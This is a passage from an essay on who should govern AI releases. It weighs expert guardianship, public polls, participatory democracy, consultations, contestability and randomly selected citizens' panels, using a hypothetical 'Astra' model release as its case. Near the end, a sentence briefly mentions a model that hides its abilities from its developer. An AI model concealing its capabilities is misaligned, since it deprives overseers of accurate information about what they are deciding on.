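The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if Dahl was wrong and some group does know what is best, its members would still have no right to rule. He calls the step from "she knows better" to "she may give orders" the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but that does not entitle her to lock his fridge. In a passage that Jeffrey quotes, Estlund says that having the truth "does not, by itself, warrant" authority over people who lack it.

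Estlund doesn't deny that some people have better political judgement than others. But he thinks that power over people needs a justification they could accept from any reasonable point of view, and a claim to know best doesn't meet that standard when reasonable people disagree about who knows best. Highly educated people may also share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education. Jeffrey concedes that this could happen in her institutions, and notes that white men made up 51% of American science and engineering workers in 2013.

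She replies to Estlund that power is legitimate when it interferes with people only for good reasons, and that expert bodies are especially well equipped to find those reasons. But by her own account, ordinary citizens cannot follow the reasons. They would have to trust that the experts were acting on good ones, and a self-serving council would presumably also claim to be doing so.

Brennan has a better reply. He accepts that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but argues that incompetent people lose any right to do so. A defendant can object to an ignorant jury without claiming that the wisest person in town should decide his case. This avoids the fallacy but gives up most of the argument for guardians, because the usual remedy for an unfit jury is a new trial with a better one. A country could likewise respond to ignorant voters with better-informed citizens or stricter legislators.

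### Central banks and drug regulators

A defender of expert rule can also point out that central bankers set interest rates and drug regulators decide which medicines may be sold, and hardly anyone wants to put these decisions to a vote. A government facing an election has a reason to want low rates, even if inflation follows a year later. If experts do better with money and medicine because politicians leave them alone, the same might be true of AI.

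Most of these bodies clearly hold delegated power. Congress created the Federal Reserve and the Food and Drug Administration by statute and could abolish both. It also wrote the rule that a drug must be safe and effective. In Britain, the Treasury sets the inflation target that the Bank of England must meet. The European Central Bank is closer to guardianship, because its independence rests on a treaty that the EU's member states can change only unanimously. A voter in one country who dislikes the bank's policies has almost no way to change its powers.

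Jeffrey considers a similar case, the European Chemicals Agency, which restricts what farmers may buy. Elected bodies gave the agency its power, but she suggests that such agencies might get their authority from their expertise, with politicians just recognising it. Yet if the legislature repealed the agency's powers, its chemists would know as much as before, but farmers could legally ignore them.

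The record of these institutions is therefore a good reason to protect experts from daily political pressure. It is much weaker evidence for giving them authority that nobody can revoke, since even the European Central Bank doesn't quite have that.

### A criticism of Dahl

In *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* ("Democracy and Substantive Justice"), Nikolai Shaveko (2024), a legal scholar at the Russian Academy of Sciences, attacks three arguments from Dahl's later book *Democracy and Its Critics*. He takes Dahl to say that there are no moral experts because there are no objective moral truths. Shaveko replies that the absence of such truths wouldn't mean the majority should decide, and that if they do exist, some people have probably thought about them more carefully than others. But he agrees that moral experts would have no right to impose their views, a position close to Estlund's.

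Dahl's nuclear lecture doesn't depend on moral scepticism. In it he assumed that all civilised people agree mass killing is wrong, and objected only that weapons experts have no special insight into what follows from that.

Shaveko's second criticism is more damaging. He argues that even if power corrupts, that doesn't mean the people must control it. Different parts of an elite could check one another, as courts check ministers. Voters may also be selfish, and he borrows the example of a block of flats where everyone else votes to make the ground-floor resident pay to repair the lift. For AI, his argument suggests a system in which rival laboratories, independent testers and judges would restrain one another without a public vote.

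Dahl does seem to have moved too quickly from the claim that rulers must be controlled to the claim that the public must control them. But elites who check one another may also share interests, and Shaveko admits that his system can't rule out a conspiracy among all of them. If the testers and the laboratories agreed, for instance, that the public should bear the cost of accidents, the residents of the town by the water plant would need some power of their own.

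The third argument concerns who identifies the experts. Dahl had compared citizens to patients, who may always ignore their doctor's advice. Shaveko answers that nobody elects doctors, that other professionals judge their training, and that a doctor can lose a licence without a vote. This describes medicine fairly, and choosing AI testers by popularity would be foolish. But legislatures pass the laws that give medical boards their power, so this too is a case of delegation.

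### Whom the public trusts

If experts hold power only on loan from the public, it matters whether the public wants to lend it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. They asked whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" AI systems as these became more capable. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

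"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, but some of those people may well have distrusted everyone on the list. More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. The list didn't include an independent scientific body, so we can learn little from the survey about trust in experts as such.

A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, did offer that choice. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, asking them "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies came fourth. About half of the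 respondents favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Those who knew least about AI were the most inclined to leave the decision to the companies.

People also distinguish between testing a model and making the rules. In a Gallup poll that the advocacy group Public Citizen dates to September 2025, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. When asked who should make the rules, 54% said the government, 53% said the companies acting together, and 16% said each company should write its own. These figures total more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one answer.

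Support for outside checks was still high a year later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad's Arabic report on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

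The public does not rate elected politicians much better. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it.

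None of this amounts to consent to rule by experts. A patient who says she trusts surgeons has not agreed to an operation, and she can't agree to one until she knows what the surgeon intends to do. The RAND and Bryson Gillette polls covered kinds of organisation but didn't describe a particular body's powers or how the public could remove its members. Someone who wants scientists to decide may assume Congress could overrule them.

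The Future of Life Institute treats public agreement as a requirement separate from safety. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a statement the institute sponsored, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and has "public buy-in". On this view, even proof of safety from the world's best scientists would not be enough to lift the ban.

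Trust also changes with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) asked adults in February how confident they were in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and found that Democrats had become the more doubtful party. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, attributes a similar gap in another survey to Republican control of Washington. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans also differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A legislature can change what it delegates to experts when trust shifts, but guardians would keep their power even after the public stopped trusting them.

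## The case for broad public participation

People who trust neither the companies nor the politicians with AI may want a say in decisions about it. Participatory democrats think they should have one. Some argue that the public knows things experts don't, others that people become competent by taking part, and others that nobody may endanger people without their agreement. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the claim that democratic methods produce better outcomes from the claim that they prevent illegitimate authority or coercion. The distinction matters because proof that experts make better decisions would weaken the argument from the public's knowledge but barely affect the argument from consent.

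### Where the shoe pinches

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), John Dewey, the American philosopher who answered Lippmann, compared a policy to a shoe. The person who wears it knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey thought that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with private interests and private knowledge. He thought ordinary people needed only to judge what the experts' findings meant for their common concerns, not to carry out the investigations themselves.

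Dewey used "a public" to mean the people indirectly affected by other people's dealings, when the effects are serious enough that somebody should look after them. The town downstream of the water plant belongs to Astra's public in this sense, even if its residents have never bought anything from OpenAI. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, divides the work between residents and experts much as Dewey did. Residents would have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would contribute within those limits.

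In the Astra case, OpenAI or a regulator would have had to consult the people who run and depend on vulnerable systems before the release. An operator at the water plant might know that the manual valves no longer work, and a nurse might know how long her ward can manage with paper records. A security specialist could easily miss these facts, which affect how bad an attack would be.

But Dewey's argument works better for technologies already in use than for the first release of a dangerous one, because the person in his comparison has already worn the shoe. In August 2026 nobody had lived with a publicly available model like Astra, so nobody could report its effects from experience. The residents could say what a week without clean water would do to them, but not how likely Astra was to cause one.

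### Learning by taking part

Schumpeter thought that people could not be taught good political judgement. In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), the British political theorist Carole Pateman called the "classical doctrine" of democracy that he criticised a myth that mixed together very different thinkers. She drew on Rousseau, John Stuart Mill and the English socialist G. D. H. Cole to argue that people develop the skills and confidence of citizens by taking part in decisions. The workplace was central to her argument, because adults spend much of their lives there and mostly learn to follow orders.

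Pateman's evidence included a five-country survey in which the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba found that people with a say in decisions at work felt more able to influence their government. This fits her theory, but confident people may also be more likely to speak up at work. People who feel competent may still judge poorly, especially about something as unfamiliar as web browser security.

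Under Pateman's argument, a public hearing on Astra in August would not have been enough. People would have needed years of practice with smaller decisions, such as whether their hospital should let an AI system schedule operations, and OpenAI's own employees would have needed a share in running the company. Such a programme would take a generation and gives little guidance about a model due for release next month. It might even be a reason to keep beginners out of release decisions, since people who learn by deciding will make mistakes, and mistakes about a scheduling system do less harm.

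### Consent to a risk

A surgeon needs her patient's permission even for an operation that would certainly help him. Someone who accepts this may think OpenAI also needed the residents' permission to expose the town to a new risk, however good its judgement was. The argument doesn't depend on the residents knowing anything special or learning anything by being asked.

Declining to be Astra's customer would not remove the risk. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues more broadly that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily.

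Under the strictest version of the argument, everyone at risk would have to agree, so a single refusal could stop the release. That rule would also have stopped cars, airlines and power stations. It has a problem even by its own standard of consent, because keeping Astra in the laboratory would leave some hospitals exposed to flaws that it could have helped them find, and their patients haven't agreed to that either.

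The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right may be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most of them also benefit from being able to travel. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to show what the town gained. It might have given the plant's operators defensive tools before releasing Astra to the general public, or paid into a fund for victims.

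Agreement could also be collective, through a referendum or a vote in the legislature. This is practical, but the argument loses some of its force because the outvoted have not consented in the way a patient does, and foreigners who use the same vulnerable software have no vote. A legislature that authorised the release would arguably satisfy the collective version without any wider participation, but asking people what they think would not. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the principle that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected, but people can give input on a decision without agreeing to it.

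### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Maas and Moreno Inglés replied to him, as did Wielinga and Buijsman in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024).

He argues first that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because AI creates no new need to justify power to the people under it. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain his view, participation is expensive and slow and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. Coercion could provide one, as could pervasive effects on people's lives or their involvement in a system of cooperation. He thinks AI adds none of these. A court's software is coercive because the court already was, and AI's pervasive effects come from the social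 structures around it.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that being unable to opt out of AI is a kind of coercion. This is a very broad use of the word, since people can hardly opt out of electricity either. Their argument that nobody can neatly separate a system's effects from those of the society that uses it is stronger. Wielinga and Buijsman offer a better counterexample in social media and search engines, which have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms.

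Himmelreich's objection looks weakest in a case like Astra. If a burglar gets a new tool that opens every lock in town, nobody would attribute the effects to existing institutions. The town's residents can fairly ask for a justification, but a law passed by their representatives might provide one, so this reply doesn't show that they must take part directly.

His second objection is that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions. Europeans already elect the governments and the parliament that passed the EU's AI Act, for example. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text doesn't determine whether companies may replace their translators with AI. They also point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants have often chosen algorithms without a political decision.

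This reply is right about the gaps, but every law has gaps, and a country could not hold a participatory process for each of them. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that where a democratically legitimate law specifically allows or forbids something, no further democratisation is necessary in principle. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is broadly sympathetic to participation in AI, also concedes that some decisions are better left to democratic institutions and laws. OpenAI's account of the Astra decision mentions no regulator's approval, so existing institutions did not fully govern that decision. But a legislature could fill that gap with an ordinary licensing law, so the objection keeps much of its force as a claim about what existing institutions could do.

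Himmelreich's third objection is that participation takes resources that the worst-off lack. They have less time, less money and fewer connections, and they may not be free to organise, so a process meant to help them can end up favouring everyone else. Wielinga and Buijsman take this seriously, and add that marginalised people may do unpaid work explaining their lives to a committee while the benefit goes to the company, which can then sell its product more easily. They propose paying participants and focusing participation on rules for AI, which takes less work than helping to design it. Maas and Moreno Inglés would include representative groups rather than everybody. *The urban right to AI* adds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that the cost of participation should be compared with the cost of harmful systems.

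These are good replies for a group of a hundred people, but for a whole country the cost is discouraging. Paying roughly 260 million American adults $20 an hour to spend five hours studying one release would cost $26 billion. Without payment, most participants would be people with spare time and a stake in the result. This objection defeats the idea that everyone should study every major release, but I would not call it fatal to participation.

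The fourth objection is that broad participation is morally short-sighted and creates its own oversights and moral problems. For example, a vote among the customers who wanted Astra sooner would have been a poor measure of the risk to anyone else. Neither reply answers this objection directly. Wielinga and Buijsman warn that majority voting can ignore minorities, and they want guaranteed representation for oppressed groups, which might prevent some oversights but wouldn't help people abroad or not yet born. The objection stands, although Schumpeter and Dahl had similar complaints about elected leaders and weapons experts.

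Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. If hiring software discriminates against women, a public vote may not fix it. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process in which oppressed groups have real influence would probably help, but they accept that better remedies may exist. They mainly argue that being heard matters whatever the outcome. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they say that people suffer domination when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no power in return.

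Wielinga and Buijsman also cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may have found out that the division was already good. Either way, the experiment measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a company could exploit that feeling to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

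Himmelreich seems to be mostly right about discrimination, because a well-enforced law is a more direct remedy. But the residents' complaint about Astra is that someone exposed them to a danger without asking, and giving them some power over the decision is at least the right kind of response.

### A more democratic administration

Himmelreich accepts democratic control of AI, but he wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government rather than add participation. For Astra, this might mean an agency that has the legal power to refuse a release, publishes its reasons, hears from the people at risk and answers to the legislature. Delegating the decision this way would take far less time and effort than asking the whole country to study the model.

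His critics are closer to this than their replies suggest. Maas and Moreno Inglés complain that developers usually decide whom to invite and which suggestions to accept. They compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well but can stop at any time. They propose a legal requirement that an independent party trained in public involvement join the design process and check that developers take the input seriously. They also criticise the AI Act for asking developers to involve outsiders only "when relevant". So the dispute is partly about who should take part and how often, and less about whether companies should answer to anyone.

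Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the call to democratise AI in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

### What happened when governments asked

Agencies already have a standard way to hear from the public. They publish a document and invite comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such consultations on AI. In the American one, the agency asked about the risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. That decision is similar to the kind OpenAI made about Astra. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot take them back.

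| Country | Open for comment | Responses | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Individuals 74%, firms 9% |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |
| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510, of which 447 public | Individuals 36%, firms 24% (of the public ones) |

The three governments received 909 responses from countries with more than 400 million people combined. Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three for hearing from less than 1% of their populations, but that standard is unreasonable. Meeting it in the United States would take more than three million comments, which no agency could read properly. A few hundred people can tell a government a good deal if they resemble the population.

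The respondents probably did not represent the general public. In Colombia only one of the 73 counted as an individual, and most were academics. The American respondents appear to include more ordinary people, but a third of the individuals were anonymous, and Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the agency mostly reached insiders with a stake in the question. The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. People who want to download a model know they have an interest in the question, but those who might be harmed by its misuse have no particular reason to read the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its notices.

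The governments also made it hard to take part. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the invitation. Australia made more effort, holding eleven roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people.

The American agency said that it had "listened to concerns", but Aaronson and Moreno found that its final report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. Colombia's ministry told the two researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but they found that the plan had the same structure and content as the draft. Australia published a response that linked public concerns to particular measures, including a temporary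 group of experts to advise on safeguards.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three was truly responsive. This seems right for Colombia and perhaps too harsh for Australia, where the government answered specific submissions and created a body commenters asked for. Still, the Australian government responded to a request for public influence partly by appointing experts. Invitations to comment are also a poor test of Dewey's or Pateman's hopes, because commenters have no power over the decision and usually no chance to discuss it with one another.

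### A right to challenge

People who don't want a share in every decision may still want a way to challenge bad ones. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, call this contestability. They propose it alongside participation, partly because companies that invite the public to participate tend to control the agenda and choose who takes part. But contestability can also be a weaker demand on its own, under which experts or officials decide and the public has a right to challenge them.

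The Australian government's robodebt scheme shows how public participation can work. The scheme unlawfully used an automated system to claim back welfare payments, often from people who owed nothing. Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, press coverage and class actions helped to expose it, along with an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. As Dewey would expect, the people affected knew that the scheme was hurting them, and they had several places to complain, but it still ran for years.

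Cohen and Suzor think contestability depends on three conditions, one of which is that people can organise, because few can afford to challenge a large company alone. Most existing appeals procedures for AI systems deal with individual complaints, and courts often require proof of a concrete injury, which makes it difficult to sue over a harm that hasn't happened yet.

Power must also be divided among people who can check one another. Cohen and Suzor borrow an example from the drug industry, where a production manager who wants to overrule a quality manager's adverse finding needs the chief executive to sign off. A similar rule at an AI company would at least mean that no one could bury a safety warning without someone putting their name to the decision. The people who give the warnings also need protection from being fired.

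The remaining condition is independent information. Without it, challengers would have to rely on the company's own account of what its model can do.

Under these conditions, an association of hospitals or water utilities might have been able to see the evidence on Astra, perhaps through experts with clearance, and ask a tribunal to suspend the release. The public would have to do much less than Pateman asks of it, and no one would have the individual veto that strict consent would require. But the process would have had to be quick, since only two days passed between the Critical rating and the release. A tribunal that heard the case a month later could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw Astra, but it could not have undone any earlier attack.

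## The case for randomly selected citizens' panels

Paying every American adult $20 an hour to study one AI release would cost billions of dollars. Paying a hundred people the same rate to study it full time for twenty days would cost $320,000. Deliberative mini-publics rely on this saving by having a few citizens do the studying that nobody could ask of everyone. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* cites an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, most of them local.

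### From the question to the vote

Whoever commissions the panel decides what to ask it. For Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, which began in 2022, the government set the topic, the prime minister nominated the chair, and civil servants ran the office, according to Ni Shuilleabhain's *Reflections from the Chair* (2026). Ni Shuilleabhain, who chaired the assembly, considers the members' work free from the influence of any government department. But the question can still limit a panel's answers. If a government asked which safeguards Astra needed before release, the members could not easily answer that OpenAI shouldn't release it at all.

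The organisers then invite a random sample of the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using such panels to give or refuse consent to data collection, puts the typical sample at 10,000 to 30,000 people. Whoever chooses the address list has some influence over who ends up on the panel, since an electoral register leaves out many immigrants and homeless people. The recipients' own decisions affect its makeup more, because most of them decline.

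Those who accept give details such as their age, sex and education, and enter a lottery. The organisers set quotas, such as between 20 and 23 graduates on a panel of 100, and a computer program draws a group that meets them. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that many different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and that in widely used programs the choice between them depends partly on details of the software. Their alternative gives every group that meets the quotas the same chance, and it worked for 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried. The organisers still choose the quotas, and they usually exclude anyone with a personal or professional interest in the question. For a panel on Astra, they would have to decide whether that rules out a hospital's network engineer.

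The organisers, or advisers they appoint, then choose the reading material and speakers for the briefing. Since most members start out knowing little, these choices can shape everything that follows. Members gain some power when they question the experts, especially if they may call witnesses the organisers had not planned to invite.

Panel members also discuss the question in small groups, with a neutral facilitator who decides when to move on and whether to interrupt a member who talks too much. The 99 members of the Irish panel had an opening day and five full weekends. Someone then has to turn the discussion into proposals. If staff draft them, they can soften an awkward idea or merge it with a blander one, so members need time to correct the text.

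Several guides for organisers recommend a threshold of around 80% for the final vote. At 80%, 21 members of a 100-person panel could block Astra's release if it needed the panel's approval, or let it through if it would go ahead unless the panel objected. Most panels only make recommendations, so the government usually decides what to do with the result.

### How many people are enough

The median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members (Spada and Peixoto, 2025, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*). Suppose the public is evenly split on releasing Astra and organisers pick 40 people purely at random. The standard error of the panel's split is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 40, or about 0.08, which gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way. Support on the panel could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65% before deliberation begins. Even a policy that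 60% of the public favours would fail to get a majority on about 13% of such panels.

A randomly selected panel can have no members from some small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a panel of 40 people has about a 13% chance of including none of its members (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13).

With 100 members, the margin of error falls to about 10 points, and the chance that the panel includes no one from the group falls to 0.6%. With 1,000 members, the margin is about 3 points.

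These margins apply only to what members think when they arrive. Once they start talking, one persuasive member can sway the whole panel, and a larger panel doesn't solve that. Spada and Peixoto argue that anyone who wants to know what an informed public would decide should run several separate panels and combine their results. Combining them is fairly easy if every panel ranks the same list of options and much harder if each writes its own proposals.

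### What quotas can't fix

Organisers reduce the role of chance by stratifying, or reserving seats for different groups in proportion to their size. Reserving seats by sex, for example, guarantees that a panel of 40 won't have 28 men. Stratifying also narrows the margin of error modestly if the groups disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of city dwellers and 20% of everyone else want Astra released, and that each group is half the population. Reserving 20 seats for each group narrows the margin from about 15 points to about 12.

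Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee enough young women. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if age, income, education and region each have five equal categories and sex has two, there are 1,250 combinations. A panel would need at least that many members to include one person from each.

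Refusals are a more serious problem. In the 343 cases for which Spada and Peixoto had usable figures, the median acceptance rate was 4%. People decline because they are busy, dislike public meetings, distrust politics or expect the panel to change nothing. Suppose half the population trusts AI companies and half distrusts them, and 2% of the trusting and 6% of the distrustful accept an invitation. Three-quarters of the volunteers will be distrustful. If the gap is the same for men and women, young and old, graduates and non-graduates, a panel that exactly meets its quotas for sex, age and education will still be three-quarters distrustful, even if the organisers send more letters or add seats.

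The organisers could add a quota for trust in AI companies if they knew how common such trust was in the population and volunteers answered honestly about it. Flanigan and colleagues propose a more general correction that gives each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to their estimated probability of accepting an invitation. In the example, a trusting volunteer would get three times the chance of a distrustful one, and the panel would on average be evenly split. But organisers have no data on the people who ignored the letter, so Flanigan and colleagues estimate these probabilities by comparing volunteers with respondents to public surveys. The method can't correct for a trait that neither source records.

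Pay, childcare and travel money do help by making it easier to take part. Making service compulsory might help more, but Spada and Peixoto note that American juries, which are compulsory, still tend to be whiter, older and better educated than the population. Even with these faults, a stratified panel probably resembles the public much more closely than the people who answered the American consultation on open AI models did, though it isn't the exact miniature that some of its promoters describe.

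### Dahl, Fishkin and Landemore

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, much larger than most real panels. Its members would be chosen by lot, study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choices. They could meet remotely, hold hearings and commission research, with scholars to advise them. A separate minipopulus could decide which issues deserved attention. Dahl meant these bodies to complement elected legislatures. The proposal follows from his criticism of guardianship, because it gives ordinary people the experts' knowledge and lets them judge which risks are acceptable.

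A year would be far too long for a decision like the one about Astra, but a minipopulus could decide in advance how much protection a company must show before releasing a model with such abilities.

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed a shorter version called the Deliberative Poll. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Fishkin claims that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if it considered the issue under good conditions.

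*Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (Fishkin 2020) gives the example of a 2011 poll on whether Japan should replace its state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% afterwards. Fishkin attributes the change to people's reluctance to carry the investment risk themselves. The result is a good reason to doubt ordinary polls on unfamiliar questions. But it comes from one sample and one briefing, so it doesn't show that another group with different materials would have ended up at 29%. Nor does it show that the later opinion was wiser, which would require evidence about how deliberation affects judgement.

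In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes that assemblies of 150 to 1,000 randomly selected people set agendas and make laws, while other citizens contribute through online platforms and further panels. One of her arguments is that a lottery gives everyone the same chance to govern, whereas elections favour people who are ambitious, confident and well connected. The chances are less equal when 96% of those invited decline, some of them because they can't leave work or a sick relative.

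Her other main argument, from *Democratic Reason* (2013), is that people with varied backgrounds tend to make different mistakes, so a mixed group may solve a problem better than a group of abler people who think alike. There is also a practical reason to give panels power, since if they only advise, a government can adopt the advice it likes and ignore the rest.

Dahl, Fishkin and Landemore all offer an answer to Schumpeter, who blamed citizens' poor judgement on the lack of conditions that a panel can partly supply. A panel gives its members a definite task, and they will catch at least some of one another's mistakes. Whether it also gives them responsibility depends on its power and size. In the earlier example based on Downs, a selfish member of a committee of thirteen gained about $226 from study that cost her $200. On a panel of 101, her chance of casting the deciding vote would fall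 to about 8% and her gain to $80, and on a panel of 1,001 she would gain only $25. A larger panel is a better sample, but it gives each member less reason to study. Organisers can make up for this by paying members for their study time, and many members will care about how the outcome affects other people.

Panel members never get the quick feedback that bridge players get, though. They go home after the vote, and if an attacker uses Astra a year later, they may never find out whether their advice was to blame.

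### Lafont and blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont is the best-known critic of giving panels the power to decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she observes that supporters admire panels as a filter, which turns raw opinion into considered judgement, and as a mirror of the population. She argues that neither quality can justify giving panels power in the way supporters want.

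If a panel deserves power because it judges well, its resemblance to the public is useful only as far as it improves that judgement. Trained scientists might judge a technical question better, and so might a panel that included foreigners or excluded people likely to be biased, as courts do when choosing juries. This is again an argument for guardianship, with randomly selected citizens as the guardians. If the panel deserves power because its members are like everyone else, studying the question can weaken its claim, since members often change their minds as they learn and may no longer share the views of the wider public.

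Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. Suppose a 100-member panel votes 60 to 40 to allow Astra's release. A resident of the town by the water plant may know that some members share her values, but she has no more reason to think they were in the majority than in the minority.

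A citizen also cannot adopt a panel's decision as her own just because it is probably correct. Lafont's example is a majority decision to permit gene editing of human embryos. Some people might support it because they think the procedure is harmless, and others because they think its benefits outweigh serious risks. These reasons lead to different conclusions about other technologies, so a citizen who accepts the decision without the reasons behind it doesn't know what else it commits her to.

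Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, because a good panel gives reasons that others can examine. He adds that a government has to follow some version of public opinion, and compares choosing between versions to having a jury vote both before and after the trial, when nobody would convict on the first vote. This is a strong argument for preferring a panel to an ordinary poll, but it doesn't quite answer Lafont's objection, since the resident may read the panel's reasons and still disagree with them.

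The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, as Lafont reads her, holds that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise a body and can take its authority back. That is roughly the difference between delegation and guardianship. Lafont answers that, by this standard, people who let a dictator decide everything would live in a democracy as long as they could dismiss him later. The comparison seems unfair to a panel that settles one question and disbands, because it can't entrench itself. But taking back a panel's authority doesn't help much if its decision was irreversible, and voters can't punish members who never stood for election. As one remedy, Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, which would expose the first chamber's decisions to public scrutiny.

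Elected governments also struggle to meet Lafont's standard. A voter may choose a representative for his views on taxes without knowing what he thinks about AI releases. She has even less reason to expect OpenAI's executives, whom she didn't choose, to share her priorities.

Lafont does support panels that help the public make up its own mind. Campaigners could use a panel's findings to challenge a policy, and voters could consult them before a referendum. She even accepts giving panels some power, such as screening citizens' proposals before they reach parliament. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, doubt this is enough in polarised countries with partisan media, where a panel's arguments may barely reach the public. They suggest some citizens could reasonably treat a panel's recommendations as a trustworthy signal.

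Fishkin's more ambitious answer is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to take part in similar discussions. Almost nobody would then have to defer to a panel, but holding the holiday for each new AI model would be too expensive.

### Who writes the briefing

A panel can be perfectly representative and still reach the conclusion its organisers wanted. Careful wording might be enough to steer it. In the flu problem that Dahl borrowed from Tversky and Kahneman, a change of wording reversed the majority's choice. Organisers briefing a panel on Astra could say that the model refused 91.5% of disguised harmful requests, or that it failed to refuse about one in twelve. Both statements are accurate, but they would probably leave different impressions.

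Kyi and colleagues cite research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing. That is encouraging and plausible, since people who spend several days on a question are likely to notice some of the slant. They are less likely to notice an option or a fact that nobody mentioned. If a panel's briefing left out OpenAI's trouble detecting a model that hides its abilities, few members would know to ask about it.

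Organisers can publish everything the members read, let them call their own witnesses, and let both supporters and opponents of a release check the briefing. Dahl's separate agenda panel would keep the government from choosing the question, although somebody would still have to brief that panel. Spada and Peixoto's idea of running several panels could also help if rival groups wrote the briefings. If panels with different briefings reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to attribute that conclusion to the writers of any one briefing.

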